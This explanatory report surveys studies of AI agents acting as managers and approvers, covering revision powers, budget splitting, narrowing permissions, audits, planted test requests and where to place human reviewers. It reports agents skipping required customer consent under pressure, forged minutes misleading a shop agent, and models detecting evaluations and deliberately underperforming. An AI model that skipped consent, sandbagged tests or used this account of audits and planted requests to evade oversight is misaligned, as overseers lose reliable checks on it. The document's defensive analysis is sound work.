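In its first few weeks the café sold more than $5,700 of food and drink, but it had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that Andon's San Francisco shop is also struggling to make a profit, and that employees describe their AI bosses as "kind, but sometimes dumb". New cafés run by people often lose money too, and we can't tell from one café and one shop how much of the loss is due to the manager.

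### The power to send work back

An approver who dislikes a request can return it for more work instead of refusing it. Agachan and colleagues tested whether this power helps when both the manager and the workers are AI agents. Language models acting as a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager produced two business reports on each of 43 gaming laptops, using specifications and customer reviews. In the hierarchical version, the manager could reject anyone's work and order a revision, up to twice per report. In the flat version, it could only comment. The roles, the tools, the data and the model in each role were the same in both versions.

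Five models then scored the 86 reports. They rated the flat team higher for usefulness (4.72 against 4.62 out of 5) and clarity, and gave it a better overall score on 28 of the 43 laptops. The differences were small, but the hierarchical team used 51.5% more tokens, the small units of text that developers use to measure a model's work.

The loss seems to come from the revisions. Before the manager sent anything back, the hierarchical team's draft was indistinguishable from the flat team's report. In the 11 cases where the manager never used its power, the hierarchical reports did no worse. When the manager did order a revision, the writer typically kept about 88% of the old draft and added more words like "may" and "could". It hedged its claims without reconsidering the analysis behind them.

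If a research team's agent behaved like this, a manager who doubted that a job needed 400 processors might get back the same request with more caveats. The new version would look as if it answered the objection, and it could even be harder to refuse, since each claim would be easier to defend.

The evidence is not conclusive. The five judges were the same models that had written the reports, and they may rate cautious wording lower than people would. Some of the added caution could also have been justified. Two people compared 20 of the pairs without knowing which team had written which report. They preferred the flat version in 21 of 39 choices, which is close to chance, and they disagreed with each other.

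Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager's power to order revisions helps when the manager can verify something and does harm when it can only offer an opinion. Their experiment supports only the claim about harm. Both teams got nearly all the laptops' specifications right, so the manager had almost no factual errors to catch. For the claim about benefit, they rely on other work, including OrgAgent, a system whose hierarchy did better than a flat team on questions with short, checkable answers. The problem may also lie more with AI workers than with AI managers, since Zohrehvand and other colleagues found in a separate experiment that an AI manager improved a human team's performance.

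### Directing the work or reviewing it

Bug repairs can be checked by running the program's tests. Liu gave bugs from a set of 200 real bugs to two models, the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the cheaper GPT-5-mini, in several arrangements. In the most complete arrangement, the manager read the bug report, told the worker what to investigate, wrote a plan and reviewed the repair. The manager could not open the code, so it relied on what the worker sent.

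| Arrangement | Bugs tried | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Strong manager directs and reviews a weak worker | 200 | 62% |
| Strong model alone | 200 | 60% |
| Strong manager only reviews a weak worker | 199 | 53% |
| Weak model alone | 200 | 51% |
| Weak manager directs and reviews a weak worker | 50 | 42% |
| Weak model alone, on the same 50 bugs | 50 | 44% |

A strong AI manager that directed the work raised the weak worker's success rate by 11 percentage points. One that only reviewed the work raised it by 2 points, a difference of about five bugs that could easily be chance. Reviewing is the part that resembles approval, and the top managers in Bower's study also had little influence at that stage.

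When the weak model was both manager and worker, it fixed one fewer bug than it did alone and, by Liu's estimate, used about five times as many tokens. Seymour Cash and Claudius also ran on a single model. Anthropic blames the two agents' shared blind spots, while Liu thinks a manager needs to be more capable than its worker. Using a different model of the same strength as manager should help if the problem is shared blind spots, but only a stronger one will help if the problem is lack of ability. Liu's strong manager was both a different model and a stronger one, so that result fits either explanation.

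The manager in this study never ran a test, although the bugs were testable, so the study does not show how an AI manager would do with a reliable check of its own. The tests covered only the final repair, so they do not show how many faulty repairs the manager approved. An unrepaired bug might mean that the manager accepted bad code, or that it kept rejecting bad code until the worker ran out of attempts.

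In Liu's early trials on five bugs, teams whose manager could read the code repaired at most one, while later versions without that access repaired two or three. Managers who could read the code tended to announce that somebody had already fixed the bug. Five bugs are too few to settle anything, and the versions differed in other ways. But much of the case for AI approvers rests on their ability to read all the evidence behind a request, and these trials are a small warning that a model can read the evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion.

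### Do agents know how much they need?

An agent that requests resources has to estimate how much its job will take, and it may not know. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the resources five models used while attempting box-pushing puzzles, searches for information, software bug fixes and the management of a simulated warehouse. It then showed each model its own run again, one step at a time. At every step, the model had to give a range for the resources it would need to finish the job, or declare that it could not finish within the budget.

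On every kind of task, all five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at forecasting.

Unlike the padded requests in the earlier examples, a request can also be too low because the agent, like its approver, does not know what the job needs. Suppose an AI worker honestly estimates that a job will cost $80,000, but it ends up costing $130,000. The department head in the computing example can approve up to $100,000 at a time, so she approves the $80,000 and later another $50,000. The division head, who should have decided on a job of that size, never hears about it, just as if the worker had split the request to avoid the limit. Under a rule like HM Treasury's, the second request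 would send the whole job to the division head, but by then the company would already have spent most of the money.

An approver asked to keep a job going also needs to know how far to trust the worker's forecast. Suppose 100 jobs are 60% of the way through their budgets, and half will fail. Workers expect success on 70% of the jobs that will fail and 97% of the jobs that will succeed. A manager that continued every job whose worker expected success would continue about 84, of which 35 would fail. But of the 16 or 17 workers who reported that they could not finish, about 15 would be right. The manager should believe workers who say they can't finish and look for other evidence about the confident ones.

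Lin and colleagues' results suggest that such warnings are useful even though they often come late. Stopping each run as soon as the model declared it impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

Training can help somewhat. In about 90% of cases, a small Qwen model trained on the box puzzles correctly judged whether it could finish, up from about 26% before training. Its cost ranges still missed the true cost more than half the time. Models trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17–36% of their score.

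The models also had nothing to gain from a high or low estimate, so BAGEN measures whether they can forecast their needs, but not whether they would do so honestly if several teams were competing for the same processors.

### Spending too soon, and dividing a budget

Agents can also commit a limited budget before they know how best to use it. In *ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026), a model faced 60 problems of eight kinds, one after another. It could build at most three tools, each of which would solve every later problem of one kind. Three of the kinds made up most of the problems, so it was better to wait until a kind had appeared twice before building a tool for it.

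Wang and Xu first presented this choice as a game about drawing coloured balls. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly waited, making only 4–28% of their choices the first time they saw a colour. When they had to write working scripts for mathematical problems instead, they made 88–100% of their choices the first time they saw a problem. Opus noted during the game that it was still gathering information. In the script task, it started writing a script for the first problem it saw and mentioned the budget only when little of it was left.

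The mistake lost so many points partly because Wang and Xu always put a rare kind of problem among the first three, to penalize models that built too soon. On these sequences, waiting for a kind to appear a second time earned an average of 43 points, compared with about 35 for building at once. Wang and Xu calculated that the two strategies would have scored almost the same, 37.0 and 36.7, on sequences without this design. The two GPT models also ran with their reasoning switched off. The experiment is better evidence that the same model can budget well in one setting and badly in another than of how much companies would lose from bad budgeting.

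The models were much more patient when they only had to choose which kinds of problem to solve, without writing any code. Wang and Xu therefore suggest that one agent should decide which tools to build and another should build them. This resembles Fama and Jensen's separation of ratifying from implementing, except that the worker has no conflict of interest. Instead, the worker seems to stop considering the budget once it starts on the immediate problem, and an approver who does none of the work might keep considering it. Wang and Xu have not yet tried this arrangement.

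Early experiments have also tested how well AI managers divide a fixed budget among workers. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe experiments by Hamri and Talgam-Cohen in which one agent split a budget among the agents that carried out a project's stages. In the alternative arrangement, the agent only estimated how much quality each amount of money would buy at each stage, and a conventional algorithm calculated the split from these estimates. Projects kept more of their quality when the algorithm calculated the split, and its advantage grew as budgets became tighter and projects harder.

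According to Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, agents in early tests could tell tasks apart and predict what each would need, but could not always turn those predictions into the best division. This is consistent with BAGEN's seemingly less favourable finding, since a model may know that testing a program will cost twice as much as planning it and still underestimate both. If so, a company could use its AI managers' estimates to divide a budget that somebody else has set, and be more careful about using them to decide its size.

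None of these studies tested a hierarchy of AI managers who pass requests for resources up from one level to the next. Seymour Cash was one approver over one shopkeeper, and the managers in the laptop and software experiments judged work that was already under way. Xu and colleagues built hierarchies with three levels of AI supervisors, but they measured what happened to instructions as they passed down the levels. A test of approvals would have to start with requests whose merits the researchers already knew, including some that every level ought to refuse.

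## Which safeguards restore scrutiny, and do they work on AI approvers?

An organisation can limit what one signature commits, choose its approvers more carefully, inspect their decisions, or give somebody else the power to stop them, even though it cannot see how much thought went into a signature. Kiewiet and McCubbins, in *The Logic of Delegation* (1991), called these safeguards contract design, screening and selection, monitoring and reporting, and institutional checks. They wrote about how majority parties in the US Congress delegate to committees, the president and the bureaucracy, and they disputed the common view that such delegation always ends in abdication. According to notes on the book at adambrown.info, a principal uses contract design and screening before delegating, and monitoring and institutional checks afterwards.

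These safeguards depend heavily on politicians and officials having careers to protect. An AI manager may have nothing similar to lose. But a company can build an AI manager's limits into software and test the manager far more often than any employee would tolerate.

### Budgets that agents must split

For people, contract design covers pay, duties and the signing-authority rules that limit each post. *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts* (Mookherjee and Reichelstein, 1995) found that, in theory, the extra incentive problems of delegation can disappear if the principal monitors each agent's contribution well enough and everyone signs contracts in a particular order. But it also found that these conditions are generally necessary, and in research it is often hard to tell who contributed what.

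A superior who grants an approval limit gives up none of her own authority. A budget can be set up so that whatever one person receives comes out of someone else's share.

Suppose an AI manager has 1,000 units of computing. It gives one worker 400 and another 300, and keeps the remaining 300. The first worker then passes some of its share to two helpers.

| Agent | Receives | Passes on | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
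| Manager | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| First worker | 400 | 250 | 150 |
| Second worker | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| First helper | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Second helper | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The last column adds up to 1,000, and still would if the helpers took on helpers of their own. If each agent had instead received a copy of the manager's limit, the five of them could have spent 5,000 in total.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library that splits budgets in this way. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a manager with 1,000 units could give a worker −200 and end up with 1,200. An auditor who checked only the total would have found nothing wrong, because the two accounts still added up to 1,000, but the manager could spend 200 units that did not exist. The next version required every amount to be finite and not below zero.

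*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with a team whose AI agents asked each other for clarification in a loop for eleven days before anyone noticed, at a cost of $47,000. To test limits on such waste, Ye and Tan had one agent write code and another review it on 70 programming problems. The limited pair had a budget of 50,000 tokens, half as many rounds of revision, and regular reminders of how much budget remained. With these limits, average use fell by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The agents solved 52.9% of the problems with limits and 60% without. That difference could be chance, but a sample this small could also miss a real drop in performance. Average use was far below the budget, so the reminders and the shorter process probably saved more tokens than the cap did.

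In another of their experiments, three agents shared a budget to research 50 topics. The agents' allowances never added up to more than the total, but one agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used about 56,000 before the software stopped it. The software can count the tokens used in a call to the model only after the call ends, so it can prevent the next call but not shorten the current one. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% of the budget as a reserve. In the example above, if the second worker overran its allowance by the same proportion, it would use 120 extra units, so a reserve of 150 would cover one such overrun but not two.

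*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that, before a call begins, sets aside the largest amount the call might use. It then counts the actual use against the agent and every agent above it in the chain, so a manager's account includes everything its subordinates have used.

None of this software can determine whether the job needs 1,000 units. If 600 would have been enough, a perfectly divided budget still wastes 400. Zhang and HM Treasury both treat a budget as a limit on permitted work, not as permission to do it. The budget can also be divided badly, leaving one worker stuck for lack of 50 units while another finishes with 200 to spare. Ye and Tan return unused units to a shared pool, but somebody still has to approve requests for them.

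### Permissions that can only narrow

Attenuation can apply to kinds of action as well as amounts. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, give the example of an agent that may edit proposals but not budgets, and they also allow authority to expire after a few seconds. The access tokens that most online services use were not built for this, because their contents stay fixed once issued and an agent that delegates to another agent needs one token nested inside another.

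In Zhang's system, an action goes ahead only if the agent has permission for it, it falls within the current task, the budget covers it, and a fixed policy or a person approves it. A person's approval cannot make up for a missing permission, and a message cannot grant authority by claiming to. The forged board minutes that led Seymour Cash to give everything away might still have changed what the shop's agents asked for under such a system, but they would not have changed what the software let the agents do, provided nobody had already given them permission to sell below cost. In Zhang's own tests, the software blocked all 119 actions it should have blocked and allowed all 119 it should have allowed.

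The alternative is to write the rule into the agent's instructions and rely on the agent to follow it. Sikaroudi compared the two methods in airline customer service, where policy requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change to a booking. Simulated customers pushed back the first time an agent asked for confirmation and told it to get on with the job. Agents with the rule in their instructions made changes without a "yes" in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 13 of 50 with the older gpt-4.1. Concordat withheld the tools for changing bookings until the customer's latest message contained a "yes", and its agents did not break the rule in any run.

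That zero follows from the design, because the software and the researcher used the same test for a "yes". The more informative results are that the written rule held with cooperative customers but failed under pressure, and that withholding the tools had little effect on how many runs the agents completed. With Haiku, Concordat's agents completed 105 of the 128 runs, compared with 112 for the standard agents. With gpt-4.1, they completed 22 of 50, compared with 20. Neither difference was statistically significant.

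A company can rely on software to stop an AI manager from approving more than $100,000, whatever a team tells the manager, but not to enforce "approve only what the job needs", because no simple software test can determine what the job needs.

These methods are also easier to apply inside one company than between several. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, found no standard in use for verifying authority that has passed through several delegations. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and found few documented systems that reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within the authority that person delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards.

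### Who answers for a long chain?

A person who instructs an AI assistant cannot reasonably audit the fifth agent down the chain. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens below it or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. Elsewhere in the chain, liability follows the contracts. If A delegates to B, B delegates to C, and C's mistake harms A, A holds B responsible and B seeks compensation from C.

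Suppose the chief executive of the invented company puts a firebreak wherever work would leave the company. An AI division manager gives a task to an AI department manager, which gives part of it to a worker. If the worker wants to use an outside supplier's agent, it must stop unless somebody accepts responsibility for what that agent does. The supplier might accept that responsibility for a fee, much as an insurer would.

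Accepting liability means much less inside the company. An AI manager owns nothing that anyone could claim. Otsuka and colleagues note that agents have no legal personhood, and that no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous agents. Responsibility has to fall on a person or an organisation, and a company that owns every agent in the chain would be claiming against itself. For the company's own agents, the useful part of the proposal is the duty to stop.

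Someone must also be able to stop an agent that does not stop on its own. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes the principal, who can withdraw an agent's authority to act, from the owner, who can shut the agent down. A supplier may own an agent that acts for a customer, so Ferreira wants every agent to have an identifiable owner who can switch it off.

Firebreaks are still a proposal, and it is hard to decide where to put them. With very few, an early misunderstanding can pass through many links of the chain, but with very many, the human principal gets frequent requests for fresh authority and may start granting them without reading them.

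### Testing approvers before appointing them

Organisations screen human approvers by their qualifications, training and record. These reveal something about competence but little about who will still read each file carefully after dozens of others. A company can test an AI manager much better, because it can try the model on the job itself. It can send each candidate model several hundred requests, some of them deliberately bad, and count the mistakes.

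The test needs good requests too, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. Suppose model A refuses 90% of bad requests and 30% of good ones, while model B refuses 70% of the bad and 5% of the good. If 10 of every 100 requests are bad, A approves one bad request and refuses 27 good ones, while B approves three bad requests and refuses 4.5 good ones. A is the better choice only if the harm from a bad approval is more than about 11 times the benefit of a good one. Planting more requests makes the results more precise. With 200 bad requests, a measured catch rate of 70% is accurate to within about 6 percentage points, compared with about 20 points when there are only 20.

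The same planted requests can show which two models to pair. Suppose that out of 200 bad requests, model A misses 40, model B misses 44 and model C misses 60. A and B have 30 misses in common, while A and C have only 15. C is then the better partner for A even though it misses the most on its own, unless it also refuses many more good requests.

Buying the two models from different developers is a poor substitute for counting the errors they share, since the leading models in the earlier experiments had many errors in common even when different companies had made them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that dependence on a few underlying models, or on a few methods of safety training, could create a single point of failure. Two developers that use the same method might leave the same weakness in their models.

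An AI manager also needs another screening test after every update or edit to its instructions, because either can change it overnight. A person who passed a course last year doesn't change so abruptly. Each new test needs new bad requests if the old ones may have leaked. Writing these requests takes skill, because a test with crude ones measures very little.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which advanced models detected that they were being evaluated, and some deliberately underperformed. A company can reduce this risk by mixing planted requests into the ordinary queue and, if the manager approves one, cancelling it before any money is paid.

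A long record of good decisions can be weak evidence because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, an agent can build a good reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. They prefer separate credentials for separate skills. By the same reasoning, an AI manager that has approved a thousand routine renewals without a mistake has shown little about how well it judges research projects.

### Patrols and alarms

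In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz likened two ways of monitoring to police patrols and fire alarms. On a patrol, the principal examines a sample of decisions without waiting for a complaint. A fire alarm is a complaint from someone affected by a decision. Fire alarms save the principal a lot of work because other people look for the problems.

Complaints reveal only mistaken refusals, because a mistaken approval leaves nobody with a grievance. A company that relies on complaints to check its approvers therefore pushes them towards leniency.

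The company could detect false approvals by showing approved requests to other teams that want the same processors. Those teams know enough to recognize a bad request and have a reason to object to it. But they also benefit from blocking good requests, so somebody must judge the objections and perhaps charge teams for frivolous ones. AI workers could easily raise such objections, but if they tend to miss the same problems as the approver, a lack of objections is only weak evidence that an approval was sound.

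Monitoring is costly and agents can manipulate it, according to the notes on Kiewiet and McCubbins's book. Reports along a chain are especially easy to manipulate. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that when A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A should rely on a signed report from B about C's work, which might give a quality score and the processor-hours used. The signature proves that B wrote the report and that nobody has altered it, but not that C's work was good. A also receives B's conclusion without most of the evidence. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a trusted third party certify B's methods, which helps if B is careless but helps less if B wants C to look good.

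A random audit that bypasses B avoids this. The chief executive draws a sample of completed requests, and someone who reports directly to her checks the team's original evidence. The auditor should not rely only on the AI manager's stated reasons, since a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. For computing requests, one of the best sources is the record of what the job used. If a team asked for 400 processors and never ran more than 200, that record is nearly enough to show that the request was too large.

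However, an auditor who looks only at the final bookings can miss skipped consent. In Sikaroudi's first set of runs under pressure with Haiku, an agent skipped the customer's consent in 13 tasks, and 8 of those still earned full marks because the booking ended up as the customer had wanted.

To trace a decision, the auditor also has to know which agent made it. Otsuka and colleagues report that about 46% of organisations run agents on shared access keys, and only about 22% give agents their own identities. With a shared key, the log may show that a purchase was approved but not which agent approved it.

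### How many audits are enough?

Suppose reading a request costs an approver *c*, a fraction *q* of requests are bad, and an audit takes place with probability *a*. If an audit finds that she approved a bad request, she pays a penalty *P*. She does better by reading if

*a* × *q* × *P* > *c*.

If one request in ten is bad, the penalty is $10,000 and reading a request costs $200, the audit rate must reach 20%, or 48 audits a year for 240 requests.

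This audit rate is enough only if nobody makes mistakes. If the approver catches only 80% of the bad requests she reads, the rate must rise to 25%, because reading protects her less from the penalty. If the auditor also misses half of all false approvals, the rate must reach 50%. If the penalty applies only to false approvals, she can avoid it by refusing every request unread, so the audits must also cover refusals.

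Under the formula, if the levels below become so careful that only 2% of requests are bad, the company must audit every request to keep the approver reading. Planting requests it knows to be bad is cheaper, because the company needs no audit to discover that she has approved one. If one request in 50 is a plant, an approver who signs without reading expects to lose $200 per request, which is what reading costs. That takes about five planted requests a year, plus one or two to make signing unread more expensive than reading, provided she cannot recognise them.

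For an AI manager, reading a request might cost $5 or less, and the formula would then require audits of only 0.5% of requests. But the formula depends on *P*, and it is unclear what could serve as *P* for a system with no salary and no next job.

A company could lower the score it uses to train the model, which would change how later versions behave. It could also mention a penalty in the instructions, but a model may not weigh an imaginary $10,000 as a person weighs a real one. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving agents with a poor record lower caps and more supervision, which protects the company even if it has no effect on the agent. Ye and Tan point out that many agents exist for a single task and then disappear, leaving nobody to punish. Their software therefore halts an agent that overspends and holds the agent that set its allowance accountable. Otsuka and colleagues add that many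 copies of one model can run at once. Restricting one copy does not affect the others, but a correction to the model can reach them all.

Financial penalties can still influence an agent's owner. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent deposit a bond before it starts work, and lose it if somebody successfully challenges the result. The owner would provide the money, and so would have a reason to supply a careful agent. This could work between companies, but a company that fined its own AI manager would only move money between its own accounts.

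Another possible safeguard is to pay several AI checkers for agreeing with the majority. This rewards accuracy when the checkers err independently, because the majority is then usually right. But if they share errors, a checker that notices a fault the others missed would lose money by reporting it.

Audits of an AI manager are therefore more useful for measuring its rate of false approvals than for deterring them. Measurement requires a fixed number of audits, rather than the fixed share of all requests that deterrence requires. If 300 approvals chosen at random include no false ones, the company can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the manager's approvals are false. For a manager that approves 24,000 requests a year, 300 is a little over 1%, while a 20% audit rate would mean 4,800 audits. The result holds only for the version of the model that the company tested and for similar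 requests, and it is worthless if the auditor is another model that overlooks the same faults.

### A checker, a veto and someone who sees the total

Institutional checks give a second agent power over the first. In a chain of approvals, the simplest check is to name one approver who must read each request, which removes the volunteer's dilemma. The other signers then confirm only what they are in a position to know, such as whether the money is available. If the managers are AIs, the company can write these duties into their instructions. The risk is that scrutiny now depends on one reader, so the random audits should concentrate on that approver.

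Someone outside the chain can also hold a veto, preferably someone who gains nothing from the approval and knows something the checker does not. If an AI system holds the veto, its score should count the value of the good projects it blocks as well as the cost of computing.

A veto does little if the people it restrains can remove it. In human organisations, the rules for changing a signing-authority matrix usually matter as much as the matrix itself. Concordat sets similar rules for changing software agents. In one example, a refund agent must verify the customer's identity, propose an amount and wait for a person to approve it. If a developer writes a faster version that skips straight to the refund, Concordat rejects it before it can run. Any step reserved for a person must stay that way in every later version. These rules protect the order of the steps, but a developer with full control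 of the system could presumably stop using Concordat.

Neither the checker nor the veto-holder will notice that requests of $40,000 each add up to $9.6 million if both see only one request at a time. Someone has to review the requests together, which is tedious for people and usually waits until the end of the year. An AI reviewer could compare each new request with every earlier one on the day it arrives, and report that twelve units are buying the same service from the same supplier. Zhang's method of charging each expense to every level above would supply the running totals. The reviewer would still have to judge whether the requests belong together, and it would need the authority to hold a request back, not just report it.

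Tomašev and colleagues describe a security risk that resembles split purchases. Someone can divide a harmful goal into tasks that each look harmless and give them to different agents.

### Where to put the human approvers

Suppose the company receives 1,000 requests a month, of which 100 are bad. An AI manager refuses 70 of the bad ones and approves the other 30 and all 900 good ones. One person has time to read 50 of the approved requests properly, at 15 minutes each.

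If the reviewer reads 50 approvals chosen at random, she will see one or two of the 30 false ones. If she reads the 50 largest, she will probably see no more than that, but she will protect much more money if those 50 account for 40% of the total. If the AI manager marks the 50 approvals it is least sure of, and one in five of those is false, she will see ten. Reading the marked approvals looks like the best use of her time, but the AI manager cannot mark faults it does not notice, and the company most needs a person to catch those.

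A mixture makes sense, such as 30 large requests, 15 marked ones and 5 chosen at random. The random ones will rarely catch anything, but the company needs them to estimate how often the manager is wrong when it is confident. At 60 a year, they would take five years to reach the 300 audits above, so the company might raise their share for a few months whenever it installs a new model.

More referrals can mean less scrutiny of each request. If the manager marked 200 requests instead, she would have less than four minutes for each. Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who are constantly asked to verify requests begin to approve them by habit. They would let routine work proceed uninterrupted and require a written justification or a human decision only when a case is uncertain or unusual.

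When a person should check a decision also depends on whether a mistake can be undone. The company can stop a computing job halfway if it turns out to need only half the processors, so a person can check it after it has started. The company cannot easily take back a signed contract or a job offer, so a person should check those first.

A human approver at the top of the chain would see few requests, and mostly through other managers' conclusions. Lower down, she would be closer to the evidence but have far too many requests to read. The company can get some of the benefits of both positions by keeping her high in the chain and sending her the original evidence with each request. She should also reach her own verdict before seeing the AI manager's, because people who inspected circuit boards that a reliable robot had already checked seemed to pay less attention.

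Some companies may want a human signature mainly to have somebody to blame. Researchers call this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. A person who signs 200 requests a day, and has no time to read them and no practical way to refuse, takes responsibility without adding scrutiny.

Approvers can lose their skill too. If AI managers handle every routine request, people see only the hardest cases and forget what a normal request looks like. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some work that an AI system could have done, to keep them in practice. That uses up some of the 50 readings, but without it the approver may eventually be unable to tell a padded estimate from a sound one.

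How much reaches her also depends on what AI agents do when they meet a limit. In Sikaroudi's runs with Haiku, the standard agent completed 13 that the restricted agent did not. In 11 of them, the restricted agent had handed the customer to a human after the customer repeatedly failed to say "yes". Sikaroudi then added three sentences to its instructions, telling it to explain what it needed and ask again. In the later runs with gpt-4.1, the restricted agent handed over 7 of 50 customers and the standard agent 11. The model had changed as well as the instructions, so the new instructions may not account for all of the improvement.
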